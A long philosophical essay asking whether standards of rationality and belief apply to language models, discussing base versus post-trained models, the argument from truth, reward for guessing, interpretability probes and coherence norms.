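# Whether standards of rationality apply to language models as a class

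## What it means for a standard of rationality to apply

Philosophers and psychologists use "rationality" to mean a standard for judging what a thinker believes, how it reasons and what it does. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. For several years, researchers have tested individual models with questions that psychologists wrote for people, or asked on general grounds whether a machine of this sort could think at all. They have then reported that language models are rational, or that they are not.

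The reports appear to conflict. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) tested seven models on tasks from cognitive psychology and concluded that language models, like people, display irrationality, but in a different way. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave questionnaires from several fields to a range of open-source and commercial models and found them highly rational overall, especially the larger ones.

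Whether these two findings contradict each other depends on what someone means by "language models are irrational", since both terms are ambiguous. "Language models" could mean every model ever trained, the typical model, only chatbots, or just the seven in the experiment. "Irrational" could mean bad at the job, inconsistent, or unresponsive to evidence. Some people also use it for things to which reason doesn't apply, which is a different complaint.

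### How engineers make a language model

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In the first, engineers run a network over text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, most of the probability might go to "be". An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights to bring its predictions closer to the actual next token. After many rounds, the result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

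The second stage turns the base model into a post-trained model. Developers train it on selected prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They may also reward answers that a program has verified, such as solutions to maths problems. The models that most people talk to are post-trained.

The label "language model" covers systems with different training goals. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's training goal determines which norms apply to it.

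### Arational and irrational

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of not being rational. A toaster is arational, meaning that norms of rationality do not apply to it, so it cannot break them. A person is irrational if they believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, because the norms do apply to people and contradictory beliefs violate them.

Calling a language model irrational implies both that some norm of rationality applies to it and that the model breaks that norm. The accusation is false if either claim is false. If the model is arational, the first claim is false, but that doesn't make the model rational. Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", and he took Hobbes's remark that only man has the privilege of absurdity to suggest that only a rational creature can be irrational.

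Philosophers disagree about how badly a system can perform and still be subject to standards of rationality, and the disagreement matters for language models. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. But thinkers are by nature rational, they argue, so ChatGPT does not think. They hold that when a subject never responds correctly to its evidence, it is better to conclude that it does not think than that it thinks very badly.

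Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject that step. They say that a bad inference is still an inference, and that whoever makes inferences thinks. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference. They check this point against three rival theories of inference, all of which allow for bad inferences.

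The reply looks correct for the ordinary case of a thinker who gets some things right and some wrong. It is less clear that it works for a system that never gets anything right. To call a step an incorrect inference, we need some reason to call it an inference at all, and such a system has no record of success to provide one. The reason would have to come from how the system works inside, and the three theories of inference differ on what must be found there.

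A thing that thinks can also be arational. Rocks are arational because they do not think, but Gottlieb and colleagues describe a possible mind that would be arational because it thinks only by association. In such a mind, the thought of Paris brings on the thought of France, but no thought ever serves as a reason for another. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models are like this, if they think at all.

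Even if a language model were trained only to predict the next word, it would not follow that it is arational, with no reasoning to assess. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks post-training, which optimises a model for things other than predicting text. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference leaves open whether norms of rationality apply to language models.

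It can be hard to tell whether to call a strange answer irrational or explain it in non-rational terms. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare this to the problem social scientists have long had with odd behaviour in unfamiliar cultures, and they recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists developed for it. Suppose a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word. One possible explanation, which doesn't involve a badly formed belief, is that the text reaches the network as tokens of several letters each.

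### Doing the job, and having the right states inside

Researchers also use "rational" in different ways. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed these uses and found no single definition of a rational agent. In AI, a rational agent is usually one that acts to get the best expected outcome. Economists require consistent preferences and choices that maximise utility. Philosophers more often ask whether a belief is justified, and psychologists still disagree about whether the well-known human biases are irrational or are sensible shortcuts for a creature with limited time and attention.

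Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two senses of "rational". In the deflationary sense, an AI system is rational if it does what it should do, however it manages that. In the representational sense, whether it is rational depends on its internal states, such as its beliefs, and on whether its conclusions and actions came from those beliefs in the proper way. People usually judge one another in the representational sense. For example, someone who guesses the right answer to a sum has succeeded, but people would not usually call the guess well reasoned.

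If "rational" has only its deflationary sense, the standard applies to anything with a job, and a toaster that browns the bread counts as rational. People can still disagree about what a language model's job is. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that language models can look irrational because people evaluate them by measures other than the one their training optimised. A base model that continues a muddled forum argument with more muddle has done what its training rewarded, but a user who wanted a correct answer will see a failure. Once people agree on the job, they only have to measure how well the model does it.

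It is harder to tell whether standards of rationality apply in the representational sense, because good performance alone does not settle the question. Two systems could give the same answers to every question, one because it has states that represent the world and the other by shuffling symbols that mean nothing to it. We would have to judge the two alike in the deflationary sense but could judge them differently in the representational sense, since the second may have no states for norms of belief to govern. Some philosophers would object that sufficiently rich behaviour does settle whether a system has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues divide the problem into three questions: whether a model has states such as beliefs, whether the norms apply to those states, and whether the model meets them.

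They also give a practical reason to care. People predict each other by considering what the other person believes and wants. The same method might work on a model if its behaviour comes from beliefs and desires. If the behaviour comes from a mechanism that does not represent anything, people will need other tools to explain and predict it.

### Kinds of norm

Even in the representational sense, "rational" covers several standards, and some of them could apply to a system when others don't.

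Coherence norms concern how beliefs fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Each belief might be reasonable on its own, but they cannot all be true, and a coherence norm forbids holding all three. The norm does not settle which one she should give up. Coherence norms also apply to degrees of belief. Someone who is 90% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't violates one of them.

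Other norms concern how one responds to evidence. A man who watches rain fall outside his window and still believes the day is dry violates one of these norms, even if he has adjusted his other beliefs to match, for example by believing that the water comes from a neighbour's hose. His beliefs are coherent but irrational. *Fitting Things Together* (Way, 2022) follows the usual terminology, in which substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons, such as one's evidence, and structural rationality is having attitudes that fit together. Philosophers dispute how the two relate. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) argues that structural rationality cannot be the same thing as responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

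Separating coherence from responsiveness to evidence is useful in practice when studying language models. A researcher can look for incoherence by comparing a model's answers with one another. To judge how the model responds to evidence, the researcher must first say what counts as evidence for a system that may have no senses. Candidates include the training text and the user's message, but the question is not settled.

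Norms also differ in whether they govern the beliefs someone holds at one moment (synchronic norms) or how those beliefs change (diachronic norms). A woman violates a synchronic norm if she believes that her only dental appointment this week is on Tuesday and, at the same time, that it is on Thursday. She violates a diachronic norm if she believes it is on Tuesday, reads a reminder card that lists Thursday, has no reason to doubt the card, and stays just as sure of Tuesday. If she had switched to Thursday, her earlier and later beliefs would conflict, but she would have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a model is not incoherent merely because it answers a question differently after its developers retrain it.

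The distinction between coherence and responsiveness to evidence differs from the distinction between norms that apply at a single time and norms that apply over time. Coherence norms are mostly of the first kind, and failures to respond to evidence tend to show up over time, but a belief can also fail to fit the evidence someone has at a given moment.

### Every model, or models as such, or most of them

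A claim about language models as a class is a claim about its members one at a time. Philosophers sometimes treat a jury or a company as an agent with beliefs of its own, which may be inconsistent even when each member's are fine. Language models in general do not make up an agent like that. If one company's model affirms a proposition and another company's model denies it, the two disagree, and neither has broken a coherence norm. (What exactly counts as one member, the trained network or a single running copy of it, is a further issue.)

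English lets a speaker leave out the "all" or the "most", and "language models are irrational" can carry at least four different claims.

A single model can refute the claim that every language model is irrational, either by obeying the norms of rationality or by not being subject to them. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models are generally arational, while models that developers have post-trained for truthfulness are subject to coherence norms. If they are right, coherence norms apply to some language models but not all. Whether a model counts as an exception also depends on how a writer defines the class. Gottlieb and colleagues restrict their claim about "LLMs" roughly to transformers (the dominant network design) that have had further training, such as training on human feedback, so a base model would not be a counterexample to it.

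The generic claim is about language models as a kind, just as "dogs have four legs" is about dogs as a kind and isn't refuted by a three-legged dog. To refute a generic claim, a critic has to show that the trait isn't normal for the kind, for example that it comes from one company's choice of data rather than from something language models generally share. Stoljar and Zhang's premise that a language model is rational if it thinks has roughly this form. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang offer it as true "by and large", so that evidence of human bias does not refute it. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that this removes a reason to deny the premise without giving any reason to believe it. The same objection applies to many generic claims about models. A defender can dismiss every counterexample as an exception, but unless the defender can also explain what it is about language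 models that produces the trait, the claim is just a statistical one without figures.

The claim that any model that developers post-train for truthfulness is subject to coherence norms is conditional. Only a model that had this training and was not subject to the norms would refute it, so base models are irrelevant. An experiment alone cannot show that a model is not subject to a norm, so a critic has to challenge the reasoning that links the training to the norm. Hofweber and colleagues think that one can argue in general terms about which norms apply to a kind of model, but that whether a particular model complies with them depends on its details.

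The statistical claim is that most of the models tested gave irrational answers. One model that answers rationally does not refute it. A scoring error or a badly designed task could overturn it, and if the researcher extends it to untested models, so could a larger or better-chosen sample. The claims in the 2024 and 2025 studies both seem to be statistical, though they are worded more broadly. Read that way, they are compatible, because the studies used different tasks and a "high overall level" of rationality allows many mistakes. Neither result can establish that the norms apply. A wrong answer on a logic task is evidence of irrationality only if the model is subject to norms of reasoning, and an arational system could give the same answers.

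## Whether a language model's internal states can be beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that chatbots have beliefs. According to the argument, most chatbots can tell a user what the capital of France is, so it is natural to say that they know it, and anyone who knows something also believes it. But people can learn about the world from a dictionary, and can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, even though the dictionary and the snow know nothing. Both carry information that someone else can use, and a language model might do no more than that.

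A belief has to represent the world as being a certain way. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that some internal states of language models do this, although other philosophers dispute it. They ask what else a state would need to be a belief.

### The argument from truth

People represent many things that they do not believe. A bank employee who imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, but she would be mistaken if she believed it. The belief might make her a more confident cook, but it would still be defective because it is false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, though not for imagining.

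From this they argue that base models have no beliefs. The argument runs in five steps:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. A state's standard of correctness depends on what the state is supposed to help its system do.
3. A base model is supposed to predict how text continues, and nothing else.
4. So a state of a base model is correct if it helps to predict text, whether or not it is true.
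5. So no state of a base model is a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a base model that has formed a world model, an internal picture of the things and people the text is about. An accurate world model would probably help with prediction. But a simpler, inaccurate one might sometimes predict the same text more efficiently, and its inaccuracy would then not be a fault, because its function is to predict text.

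Post-training can change what the states are for. When people rate a model's answers, they can reward it for being helpful, concise or elegant, and they can also reward it for being truthful. If they do reward truthfulness, a state that represents something false now fails at part of its job, and Hofweber and colleagues think that such a state can be a belief. (They also argue that coherence norms then apply, because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true.)

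They describe two other ways for a model's states to acquire the same purpose. One is through perception, where a model might receive images from a camera and its states might respond to them as ours respond to what we see. The other is through training on text that developers have chosen because it is true. Text that is mostly true by luck isn't enough, since the question is what the states are supposed to do rather than what they happen to do.

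Truth may not be the only standard for belief. Suppose a man believes that his lottery ticket will win because he wants it to, and it wins. His belief is true, but many people would call it defective because he had no good reason for it. This does not undermine the argument, which relies only on the weaker claim that a false belief is always defective.

A state can also be subject to a standard of accuracy without being a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Such a cell misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is there, but few people would say it holds a false belief. Training a model for truth removes one obstacle to its having beliefs, but others may remain. Hofweber and colleagues claim only that post-trained models might well have beliefs.

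### How a state could acquire a purpose

As an algorithm adjusts a network's weights, internal states form that nobody planned. We therefore cannot infer what those states are supposed to do from what the model is supposed to do without explaining how an unplanned state gets a purpose.

The biological notion of function offers a model of how an internal state can misrepresent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a perceptual state in toads that occurs when something small, dark and moving passes by. Toads with this state caught more flies, so natural selection preserved it. On one family of theories, that history gives the state the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, and the toad misrepresents its surroundings when the state occurs and no such thing is there.

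*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) sets two conditions for a language model's internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal relation to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text can supply the causal relation, because people who deal with the world write about it. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they heard of it from others.

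Training is supposed to provide the selection. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that weights which reduce a model's prediction error tend to stay, much as useful traits do in a population. They admit that mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm always pushes the weights towards lower error. They doubt that this difference matters, because in both processes we can say clearly what a goal is and which ways of pursuing it are normal or abnormal.

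A harder problem for the historical account is that two networks can differ only in their history. Suppose a faulty disk fills with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a post-trained chatbot. The copy would answer every question exactly as the original does, but no training has selected its states for anything. On the historical account, the original might have beliefs while the copy has none. A defender can accept this, as we accept that a sharp stone is not *for* cutting if a river shaped it. But the result is awkward if we want to know a model's beliefs in order to predict its behavior, since the two networks will behave the same way.

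The intentions of the people who make or use a system might instead determine its functions. Millière and Buckner note this possibility for the designers of some artificial systems. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions would then have that function however the company trained it. This approach works better for the whole chatbot than for its parts, because the company has no intentions about particular patterns of activity inside the network. Intentions also change easily: if a new owner used the same chatbot only to write jokes, its function would change, and it would be odd if it lost its beliefs at the same time.

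The historical account seems to merit more weight for that reason, but it conflicts with how Hofweber and colleagues set up their argument. They grant that a base model's states represent the world but deny that truth is the standard for those states. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state represents a thing only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, and it fails in this function when it misrepresents the thing. So if a base model's states have no such function, they do not represent the world. The woman who imagines being a chef can represent a restaurant without error, but she presumably draws on other states that do have to fit the world, such as her beliefs about restaurants. A base model would have no such states to draw on.

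Hofweber and colleagues could avoid this problem by choosing another theory of representation, such as one on which a state represents whatever shares its structure, the way a map represents terrain. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think such theories still have to appeal to causal and historical relations, because matching structures are so easy to find that almost any set of states would otherwise represent almost anything.

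### Whether a base model is only supposed to predict text

Engineers train base models to predict text, but it is less clear that each state inside a model has only that purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it may acquire by way of prediction. Similarly, natural selection preserved hearts because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping blood is the heart's function.

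In the best-known example, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a feature from a network's internal activity. For each of the 64 squares, a probe classified the square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When researchers altered the internal activity to "flip" a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

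Prediction was the only goal of this training, but the states that track the board seem to have survived because they track it correctly. When such a state gets a square wrong, the network is liable to predict an illegal move, and the mistake about the board explains the failure. It would be strange to insist that the state is not defective. (The picture is less tidy than it first looked. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, and not on one consistent method of working out the board.)

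Hofweber and colleagues would answer that accuracy is still only a means here, and that an inaccurate state would be fine if it predicted the moves as well. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related complaint, that models cannot represent the world because nobody trained them to. They reply that this reasoning would threaten human cognition too, since natural selection favors accurate states only so far as they help with survival and reproduction. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that prey animals often react to predators that are not there, since a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. The animal's alarm may be useful on balance, but each false alarm still gets the world wrong, so a state can serve some further end and still have accuracy as its standard.

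If that is right, what matters is whether training preserved a state because it was accurate, and with ordinary text this will be true of some states but not others. People write "blind as a bat", although bats can see. To predict how people write, a base model needs some state that links bats with blindness, and this state fully serves that purpose even though it is false of bats. Step 4 of the argument looks correct in this case.

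We can also describe the same state as a representation of what people say about bats, and under that description it is true. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states do not match human concepts, because the model's training and its conditions for success are so unlike ours. Perhaps a base model has states that are supposed to be true of writers and their habits rather than of bats. If so, the claim that no state of a base model has truth as its standard would be false, though this would not help a user who wanted to know about bats.

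Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a base model can acquire a truth-directed function for the length of a single prompt. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a prompt that paired some colour words with the numerical codes screens use for those colours, then asked for the codes of other colours. Whether an answer succeeds depends on the colours, not only on which words tend to follow which. The weights do not change during such a task, so it is debatable whether anything has been selected, but Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work suggesting that learning from the prompt has the same effect as a round of training.

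The claim that base models are only supposed to predict text is therefore too strong if it covers every state of every base model. Hofweber and colleagues conclude more carefully that base models *as such* do not *generally* have beliefs. This leaves open whether a model trained on game records has beliefs, and whether states that only accuracy could have preserved are beliefs.

### What post-training rewards

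Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how language models are trained on human ratings. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions with one true answer, and have the model answer each several times. People rank the answers by stated norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

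Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human ratings measures a model against the world. The raters' instructions call for true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the facts. A model trained this way that produces a false statement has failed at something it is supposed to do.

Facts affect a rating only by influencing what the rater believes. That belief influences the ranking, which the reward model then predicts. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the worry that this training may connect the model only with what raters believe to be true. They compare this worry to the old puzzle of whether perception puts us in touch only with how things appear.

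A reward based on someone else's opinion does not rule out truth as the standard for belief. A teacher marks a pupil's work by the teacher's own beliefs, and a pupil who picks up the teacher's mistake has a false belief about history, not a true belief about the teacher. But the pupil already had beliefs before the lesson and can check the teacher against books and experience. A model whose only contact with truth is the ratings can't do this, and for that model "true" and "what raters accept" differ only when the raters are wrong.

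Raters also reward several things at once. If they prefer a warm, confident answer to an accurate but hesitant one, training will preserve whatever produces warmth and confidence. Hofweber and colleagues require only that truthfulness be part of the target, and do not say how large a part. A single question that rewards truthfulness, among a million that reward style, would probably not be enough to turn a model's states into beliefs.

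Training a model to write true text also may not give it true internal states, because raters see only the text. Suppose a model has a state that represents what the rater would like to read, and the model writes accordingly. If raters like true answers, this state will help produce them, and training will preserve it, even though it represents raters and not the subject of the question. Showing that truth is the standard for a state about France requires assuming, as Hofweber and colleagues do, that such states cause the model's answers about France in the right way.

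#### Rewarding a guess

When developers score a model's answers against an answer key, the scoring rule affects whether the model does better by guessing or by admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that has no idea which of four options is correct earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. More generally, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most of the usual tests are scored this way and so encourage models to guess when they are uncertain.

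Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and not answering scores zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Training a model by marking its answers only right or wrong does not prevent it from having beliefs. The marking still rewards truth, and a model guesses best if it keeps track of which answer is most likely. A pupil who guesses in an exam still cares what is true, and does not come to believe the guess. But this training weakens the link between what a model says and what it believes, if it believes anything, so a confident answer becomes poor evidence of a belief.

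#### Rewarding a checked answer

When a program checks a model's answers to arithmetic or other problems with a definite solution, the reward depends on the truth more directly than it does with human ratings. A model that gives 391 as the product of 17 and 23 is rewarded because 17 times 23 is 391, without a rater having to judge the answer.

This tie is limited because the program usually checks the final answer, and a model may reach that answer through faulty reasoning. Models trained in this way often write out a chain of steps before they answer, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of these steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right. The written steps are text, not internal states, but the same limit applies to internal states. Rewarding the final answer does not guarantee that the states leading to it were selected for being true.

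Training a model on sums also doesn't necessarily give it beliefs about geography. On the selection account, a state gets its function from its own history. A base model may already have a state concerning the population of a remote village, and perhaps no rater or program ever tested the model on it. In that case, the state survived post-training only because nothing disturbed it.

One can reply that selection works on general mechanisms. Evolution selected ways of forming beliefs rather than particular beliefs, such as someone's belief about a certain village, and each belief inherits its standard from the way the person formed it. If post-training selects a general mechanism for retrieving information because its outputs are true, then the model's state about the village could inherit truth as its standard too. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on whether the model has such a mechanism,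 which researchers would have to check by examining the model.

#### Adding a camera

The route through perception also depends on what training rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to represent the world. Suppose engineers train a model to match photographs with their captions, and people usually caption photographs of wax bananas "bananas". The training then rewards a state that treats wax bananas as fruit. Hofweber and colleagues require states that respond properly to perception, so they need not count this model as a success, but whether a state responds properly depends more on the training rewards than on the image input.

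Success in action would do more to support counting a model's internal states as beliefs. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's movements. At least some states in these systems survive training because they help the robot choose actions that bring about the intended result. If the task is to fetch something edible, a state that represents wax as fruit will cause a failure, even if the wax is captioned as fruit.

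### Three cases

According to the argument from truth, whether a model tuned only to write fiction can have beliefs depends on what its raters reward. If they care only about enjoying the story, neither stage of the model's training rewards truth as such, so the argument implies that it has no beliefs. The model may have accurate states about Victorian London, but an invented London would serve as well if readers liked it. If the raters are instead historians who mark a story down for putting a railway in the wrong decade, training preserves some states for their accuracy about the past. Those states are candidates for belief even though the model writes only novels.

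Suppose a model's raters all falsely believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and they reward the model for agreeing. The resulting state is not defective if the standard for the model's states is what raters accept, but if the standard is truth, the state is defective and the model may have a false belief.

The second description seems better when the raters are right about most other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have the function of representing accurately and still misrepresent often, and any theory of belief has to allow for falsehoods learned from other people. The mechanism that produced the state survived because it usually delivered true answers, and here it delivered a false one. Suppose instead that the raters are wrong about a whole subject, as a panel of astrologers might be about the influence of the planets. Training then had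 no true answers on that subject to select. One could still say that the developers wanted the truth, but that appeals to their intentions rather than to the history of selection.

Hofweber and colleagues' distinction between design and luck also applies to a base model whose training text happens to be true. If two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopaedia, with the same starting weights and order of training, the two models will end up with identical weights. But if one company chose the encyclopaedia because it is reliable and the other because it was cheap, the distinction implies that the first company's model might have beliefs and that the second company's does not.

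Selection cannot explain why only one of the two encyclopaedia models would have beliefs, because every adjustment to the weights was the same in both. Only the companies' reasons differ. So Hofweber and colleagues rely on two accounts of purpose. Human ratings give a model's states a purpose by selecting them, while chosen text gives states a purpose because of what the developers intended. Someone who accepts only the selection account should treat the two models alike. It is hard to see what use there would be in treating them differently, since no question put to them could reveal which one had the beliefs. Philosophers who ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour would always treat the two alike.

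### Looking for beliefs inside the network

So far the question has been what a model's states are for. Researchers have also tried to find states that behave as beliefs should. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for any internal state that is to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the state should track the truth, at least over subjects where the model does well.
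- **Coherence:** the states should be consistent with one another. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should go with one that marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity:** one method of reading the states should work across subjects, so that a method developed on geography also works on chemistry.
- **Use:** the model should actually rely on the state when it produces its answers.

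The last condition is needed because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. A probe is a trained classifier, and a powerful one might compute an Othello board position from a record of the moves, even if the network never did. Researchers guard against this by altering the network's internal state and checking whether the output changes to match, as they did with Othello-GPT.

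Early probes for truth in general did poorly. To build such a probe, researchers label many statements as true or false, record a model's internal activity as it processes them, and train the probe to recover the labels from that activity. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, tested popular probes of this kind on negations of the same statements and found that they did worse than chance.

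A probe that had learned nothing useful would be right about half the time, so one that does worse must be picking up a feature that leads it to wrong answers. Suppose the probe responds to whether "Paris" and "France" belong together in familiar text. It will classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Millière and Buckner similarly suggest that the probes had found a superficial feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort that appears on Wikipedia.

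The result counts against the probes more than against the models, because a model could represent truth in a way that these methods missed. Still, a probe's high score on the statements used to develop it is weak evidence that it has found a model's beliefs, since such a probe can still fail on negations, which are about the easiest test of coherence.

Since then, researchers have found better ways to examine networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe three. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into many separate features without any labels from the researcher. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers used them to find features for particular people and places, for errors in code and for deception. Circuit tracing follows the steps from a prompt to an answer. Researchers who applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found that the model combined separately stored facts and used the same features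 for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. Activation oracles, from 2026, are language models trained to take another network's activity as input and answer questions about it in plain words.

These methods bear on two of the four conditions. Features that work across three languages are some evidence of uniformity, and tracing the steps from prompt to answer is evidence of use. But having a feature for Paris doesn't amount to taking "Paris is in France" to be true, since someone who doubts that Paris is in France also thinks about Paris. Millière and Buckner still cite the failure on negations in their 2026 discussion of whether anyone could reliably detect beliefs in a language model. They also describe Chalmers's 2025 proposal to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which are somewhat like beliefs and desires but lack some features of human ones.

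Even a perfect probe would not fully answer the argument from truth. A base model might have states that met all four conditions, and Hofweber and colleagues could still say that those states were accurate only as a means to predicting text. A badly trained chatbot might also have states that are supposed to be true but mostly aren't. More generally, Millière and Buckner point out that probes and interventions can show which information a state carries and how the network uses it, but not what the state has the function of representing, which has to come from a theory of function.

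They describe a further test for anyone who has such a theory, and illustrate it with grammar. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject. A researcher can check whether the model's internal state represented the subject as plural, correct only that state, and see whether the model now writes "is". If it does, there is reason to think that the model misrepresented the subject and didn't just make a mistake in producing the word. The same procedure could in principle distinguish a false belief from a guess. If a chatbot gives a wrong date and the relevant state represents that date as true, the error lies in something like a belief. If the state represents the date as no likelier than a dozen others, the chatbot was guessing, as its training may have taught it to do.

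## Why beliefs and degrees of belief should be coherent

Language models learn from text that contradicts itself. Some websites claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, others deny it, and a model's training data probably includes both. Hofweber and colleagues raise this as an objection to holding models to coherence norms. A machine-learning model is supposed to learn its data, so a model that learns contradictory data well should apparently be contradictory too, and requiring it to be consistent would mean requiring it to do its job badly. People seem to be in a different position, because our beliefs are supposed to match the world, which contains no contradictions even when our evidence about it conflicts.

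Hofweber and colleagues accept the objection for base models and reject it for models that developers have post-trained for truthfulness. If such a model holds two contradictory beliefs, at least one must be false and therefore defective, regardless of its training text.

Contradictory training data does not by itself exempt even base models from coherence norms, because a model can learn contradictory text without having contradictory internal states. A historian can study two chronicles that disagree about the date of a battle, and predict what each chronicler would write, without contradicting herself about the battle. Similarly, a network could track which claims about knuckles appear on which sorts of website. The content of a page is also a fact about the world, and people learn much of what they know from others who disagree. Contradictory data explains why a base model's *output*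 is inconsistent, since the model continues text from different websites differently. If its internal states are exempt from coherence norms, the reason must be that truth is not the standard for those states.

Hofweber and colleagues think that a model post-trained for truthfulness is still under the earlier requirement to fit its training text, so an inconsistent answer might come from a failure of rationality or from success at learning contradictory data. They propose to separate the two by training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control. The difficulty of explaining an inconsistency is no reason to doubt that the norm of coherence applies. An actor who has to learn two contradictory scripts still makes a mistake if he comes to believe both.

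### How much consistency truth requires

At least one of two contradictory beliefs is false, but the other may be true, so someone who gives up both may lose a true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) weighs these outcomes by assigning points. A true belief adds *R* points, a false belief subtracts *W* points, and having no belief on the matter scores zero. Someone who believes two propositions that cannot both be true scores *R* − *W* if one of them is true and −2*W* if neither is. When *W* is greater than *R*, both totals are below zero, so believing neither proposition is better in every case. Decision theorists say that an option *dominates* another if it does better in every possible case, and that choosing a dominated option is irrational.

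The argument fails if a false belief is less bad than a true one is good. Most of the usual tests of language models do not penalise wrong answers, so the argument fails for them. On such a test, a model that answers "yes" both when asked whether *p* and when asked whether not-*p* is guaranteed one point, whereas a model that twice says it doesn't know gets none. (A model with some idea of which answer is right can expect to do better by answering consistently.) So if training rewards truth without penalising falsehood, this argument does not even show that a model should avoid believing both *p* and not-*p*.

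A heavy penalty for false beliefs does not guarantee full consistency either. Suppose a true belief earns one point and a false one loses three, and consider a lottery with a thousand tickets and exactly one winner. Someone who believes that each ticket will lose has 999 true beliefs and one false one, and scores 996. These beliefs cannot all be true, but giving them all up would reduce the score to zero. With these values, the dominance argument rules out inconsistent sets of two or three beliefs but not a large set like this one.

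The preface paradox supports a similar point without the scoring. An author believes every claim in her book, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake, as nearly all books do. She knows that these beliefs are inconsistent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that philosophers disagree about whether she is irrational. A chatbot that answers millions of questions would be in the same position if it believed its answers and also believed that some of them were wrong. It would not improve by becoming certain that it never makes mistakes. Truth as a standard therefore gives good support to a norm against small, direct contradictions, but much weaker support to a norm that all of a system's beliefs should be consistent together.

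### Whether coherence is a norm of its own

Daoust (2020) observes that philosophers have struggled to find a justification of consistency that covers every case. They may not need one if incoherence is only a sign of another failure. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a view of this kind, which Kiesewetter defends elsewhere. Nobody's evidence can sufficiently support both *p* and not-*p*, so anyone who believes both holds at least one belief without sufficient evidence. On this view, we criticise inconsistent believers for failing to respond to reasons.

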